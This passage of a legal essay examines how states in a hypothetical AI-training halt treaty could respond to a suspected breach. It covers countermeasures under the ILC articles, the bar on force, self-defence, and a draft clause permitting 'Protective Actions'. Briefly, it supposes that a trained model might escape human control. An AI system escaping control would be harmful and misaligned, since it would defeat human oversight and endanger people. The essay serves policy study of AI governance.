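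If a second test of the same quality made errors independent of the first test's errors, two alarms would be right 81 per cent of the time. But evaluators who use the same tasks tend to make the same mistakes, and then a second alarm adds little. If B's own test is as accurate as A's and independent of it, a negative result cancels A's alarm and returns the probability of a breach to 5 per cent. A will give B's test less weight than that, since B wants to continue training, and B will discount A's test for similar reasons. A joint test would therefore be more useful to both than another test by either one.

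A would also have difficulty proving its case if a court ever heard it. A state that accuses another normally has to prove the breach. But once A admits that it withheld the records and pleads a countermeasure as its excuse, A has to justify its conduct. The International Law Commission remarks that the state offering an excuse is often the only one that knows the relevant facts. Here, though, B's company holds the model and most of the evidence about it.

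A 32 per cent probability is arguably very high when the danger is human extinction, which is a strong argument for doing something after an alarm without waiting for certainty. But it does not support every response. With 95 false alarms for every 45 true ones, a response has to do more than twice as much good when A is right as it does harm when A is wrong. Stopping chip sales or demanding a joint test could meet that standard. Resuming A's own training probably could not, because it would add a second dangerous project even when A was right about the first.

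### Who may respond in a treaty with many parties

Any state may protest, since a mere protest requires no special legal interest. A formal claim or a countermeasure requires more. The Commission's 2001 articles clearly allow both to an "injured" state, and Article 42 recognises three kinds of injury:

- B owed the obligation to that state individually, as under a treaty between two states.
- B owed it to a group, and the breach specially affects that state, as when illegal pollution at sea reaches its beaches.
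- B owed it to a group, and the breach radically changes the position of all the others with regard to further performance.

The last of these follows the exception in Article 60, and the International Law Commission gives a disarmament treaty as an example. Each party to such a treaty gives up weapons because the others do. An AI halt works in much the same way. A stopped its company on the understanding that B would stop too, and its restraint makes little sense if B continues. On this view, B's breach would injure all 39 other parties, and each could take countermeasures without having to prove any damage.

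B can point out that the Commission wanted this category to be narrow, and that most of the 39 could not train a large model whatever B did. They joined because they fear advanced AI, so their own restraint hardly depends on B's. But the Commission's other example counts against B. If one party to the Antarctic Treaty claimed an unclaimed part of Antarctica, all the others would be injured, and the commentary does not limit this to states that could have made a claim themselves. The better view is that every party to the halt is injured if B keeps training after its duty to halt has begun. If B merely sent its records a week late, only the states waiting for them would have much to complain about.

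If B's argument succeeded, the states without large data centres would have to rely on Article 48, which covers obligations that protect a collective interest. They could demand that B stop and promise not to do it again, and could claim reparation on behalf of those the breach had harmed. In the *Wimbledon* case, Japan had no stake in the ship's voyage and asked only for a declaration, while France claimed damages.

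The Commission did not settle whether such states may also take countermeasures. Article 54 merely preserves their right to take "lawful measures". In 2000 the Commission's rapporteur, James Crawford, had proposed allowing countermeasures against gross and well-attested breaches, but several governments objected. Botswana warned that powerful states would use them against weaker ones they disliked for other reasons. The Commission concluded that state practice was sparse and showed no clearly recognised entitlement.

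Dawidowicz (2015), in *Third-party countermeasures*, argues that the Commission underestimated the practice. Tanzania called such measures a threat to small states, yet it had itself taken them against South Africa, Nigeria, Burundi and Zimbabwe. After Syria's government attacked protesters in 2011, a group of sixty states backed sanctions that included freezing the Syrian central bank's assets. This is considerable evidence of what states do but weaker evidence of custom, because governments seldom say they are relying on a right to take countermeasures. Dawidowicz concedes this but replies that no other legal justification fits.

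In 2005 the Institute of International Law proposed, as a compromise, that states not injured by a breach could take countermeasures only if the international community widely acknowledged the breach. Dawidowicz denies that the law requires this, but finds that states usually issue joint statements before they act. Before states acted against Syria, for example, UN bodies and regional organisations had repeatedly condemned the violence there. In the invented dispute, two teams of evaluators disagree about one model, so a state relying on Article 48 would be wise to keep to retorsion.

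Even if all 39 states may act and each withholds something proportionate to B's breach, the total could still be far out of proportion. Article 51 does not explain how to add up measures by different states, so the states would need to coordinate.

A state outside the treaty has fewer options because B owes it nothing under the halt. Article 48 also covers obligations to the international community as a whole, such as the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery, but states have not recognised a duty to halt AI as one of these. An outside state can still protest and use retorsion.

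### Why countermeasures cannot include force

Article 50 bars A from destroying the data centre in B as a countermeasure, even if B's breach is serious and beyond doubt. In a 1970 declaration, the UN General Assembly said that states must refrain from "acts of reprisal involving the use of force". A tribunal applied the rule in 2007, after Suriname had made a military threat in a maritime dispute with Guyana. Suriname argued that it had been responding to an unlawful act by Guyana, but the tribunal called it well established that countermeasures may not involve force.

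Part of the reason is historical. Dawidowicz recalls that in 1850 the British navy blockaded the port of Piraeus because Greece had refused to compensate a British subject for damage by a mob. Only strong states could enforce their own view of the law in this way. Another reason is the risk of error. If A bombed a data centre after every alarm, in 95 of 140 cases it would attack a state that had done nothing wrong, and compensation could not reverse any deaths.

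Necessity, the excuse Hungary raised in the Danube case, would not help A either. None of the Commission's excuses covers the breach of a peremptory norm, and lawyers generally regard the ban on aggression as one.

The Security Council can authorise force to maintain international peace without finding that B broke the treaty. But any permanent member could veto the decision, including A or B if either held a permanent seat.

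### The argument from self-defence

Self-defence is a separate justification that does not depend on whether B broke the halt. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

*An International Agreement* relies on this right. It states that superintelligence anywhere on earth would threaten every party, and that because of the scale and speed of the threat, "self-defense may require pre-emptive actions". The argument is strong if its premise is true, because nobody could defend themselves once such a system had escaped human control, and a right that began only then would be useless.

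But B has not attacked anyone. Its company is training a product it hopes to sell. If the model escaped, the result might be a catastrophe for A, but it would be an accident, and B would suffer too. A state that runs a badly designed nuclear reactor also endangers its neighbours, but they have no right to bomb the reactor in self-defence. The case would be different if A had evidence that B was about to use the model as a weapon against A.

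Timing is also a problem, because lawyers disagree about whether a state may ever strike before an attack has begun, and those who think it may usually require the attack to be imminent. A knows only that a model passed certain tests, and such alarms are wrong about two times out of three. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter.

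The draft's commentary cites more recent precedents, including the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These precedents show that governments will use force to stop a technology they fear, but not that doing so is lawful. If state A may attack state B because it believes B's training is dangerous, B may attack A's data centres if it believes the same of A's training. If A's strike was unlawful, B would have suffered an armed attack and could defend itself.

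Even in lawful self-defence, A would still have to follow the rules that protect civilians in war. The International Law Commission leaves open how far self-defence excuses harm to third states.

### A treaty clause that allows disruption

The parties could instead agree in advance that they may disrupt one another's dangerous AI projects. For example, Article XII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let a party take "Protective Actions", including military ones, if there was "credible evidence" that a state was developing, or was about to develop, superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The acting state would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The Executive Council would review the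 action afterwards.

The clause could considerably change the legal position among the parties. Under Article 20 of the Commission's articles, a state that validly consents to an act, even in advance, cannot complain of it. The parties would also promise not to retaliate against measured actions that met the requirements. Most importantly, the clause would replace the objective standard with a test of evidence, so A could act lawfully on a false alarm if the evidence had been credible. That is close to the rule Mexico wanted in the *Corn Products* case, which concerned a tax on soft drinks, but the stakes here are much higher. The draft does not define "credible", so A would have to decide whether an alarm with a 32 per cent chance of being right was enough.

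A state's consent covers only what it agreed to. The International Law Commission notes that permission for commercial flights does not extend to aircraft carrying troops. In the hypothetical dispute, B could argue that it consented only to the disruption of projects to build superintelligence, and that its company is training an ordinary product below the limit.

It is also uncertain whether a state can consent years in advance to an attack that its government opposes when it happens. States often invite foreign troops onto their territory, but they usually still want them there when the troops act. A treaty cannot authorise what a peremptory norm forbids, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. A defender of the clause can argue that force used with a state's consent is not force against that state, but this is more convincing when the government still consents than when it is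 resisting the attack. Advance consent to non-forcible steps, such as disabling chips in a jointly monitored data centre, would have a much stronger legal basis.

States that withdraw are a harder case. Under the draft, a former party remains subject to Protective Actions. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to provide that some obligations survive withdrawal, so a former party's consent might formally continue. The former party would reply that it withdrew precisely to end that consent.

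The draft's authorisation clause also covers action against states that never joined. The parties can promise one another not to object to such an attack, but they cannot consent to it on the target's behalf. Against a non-party, A would need the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence, as it would without the clause.
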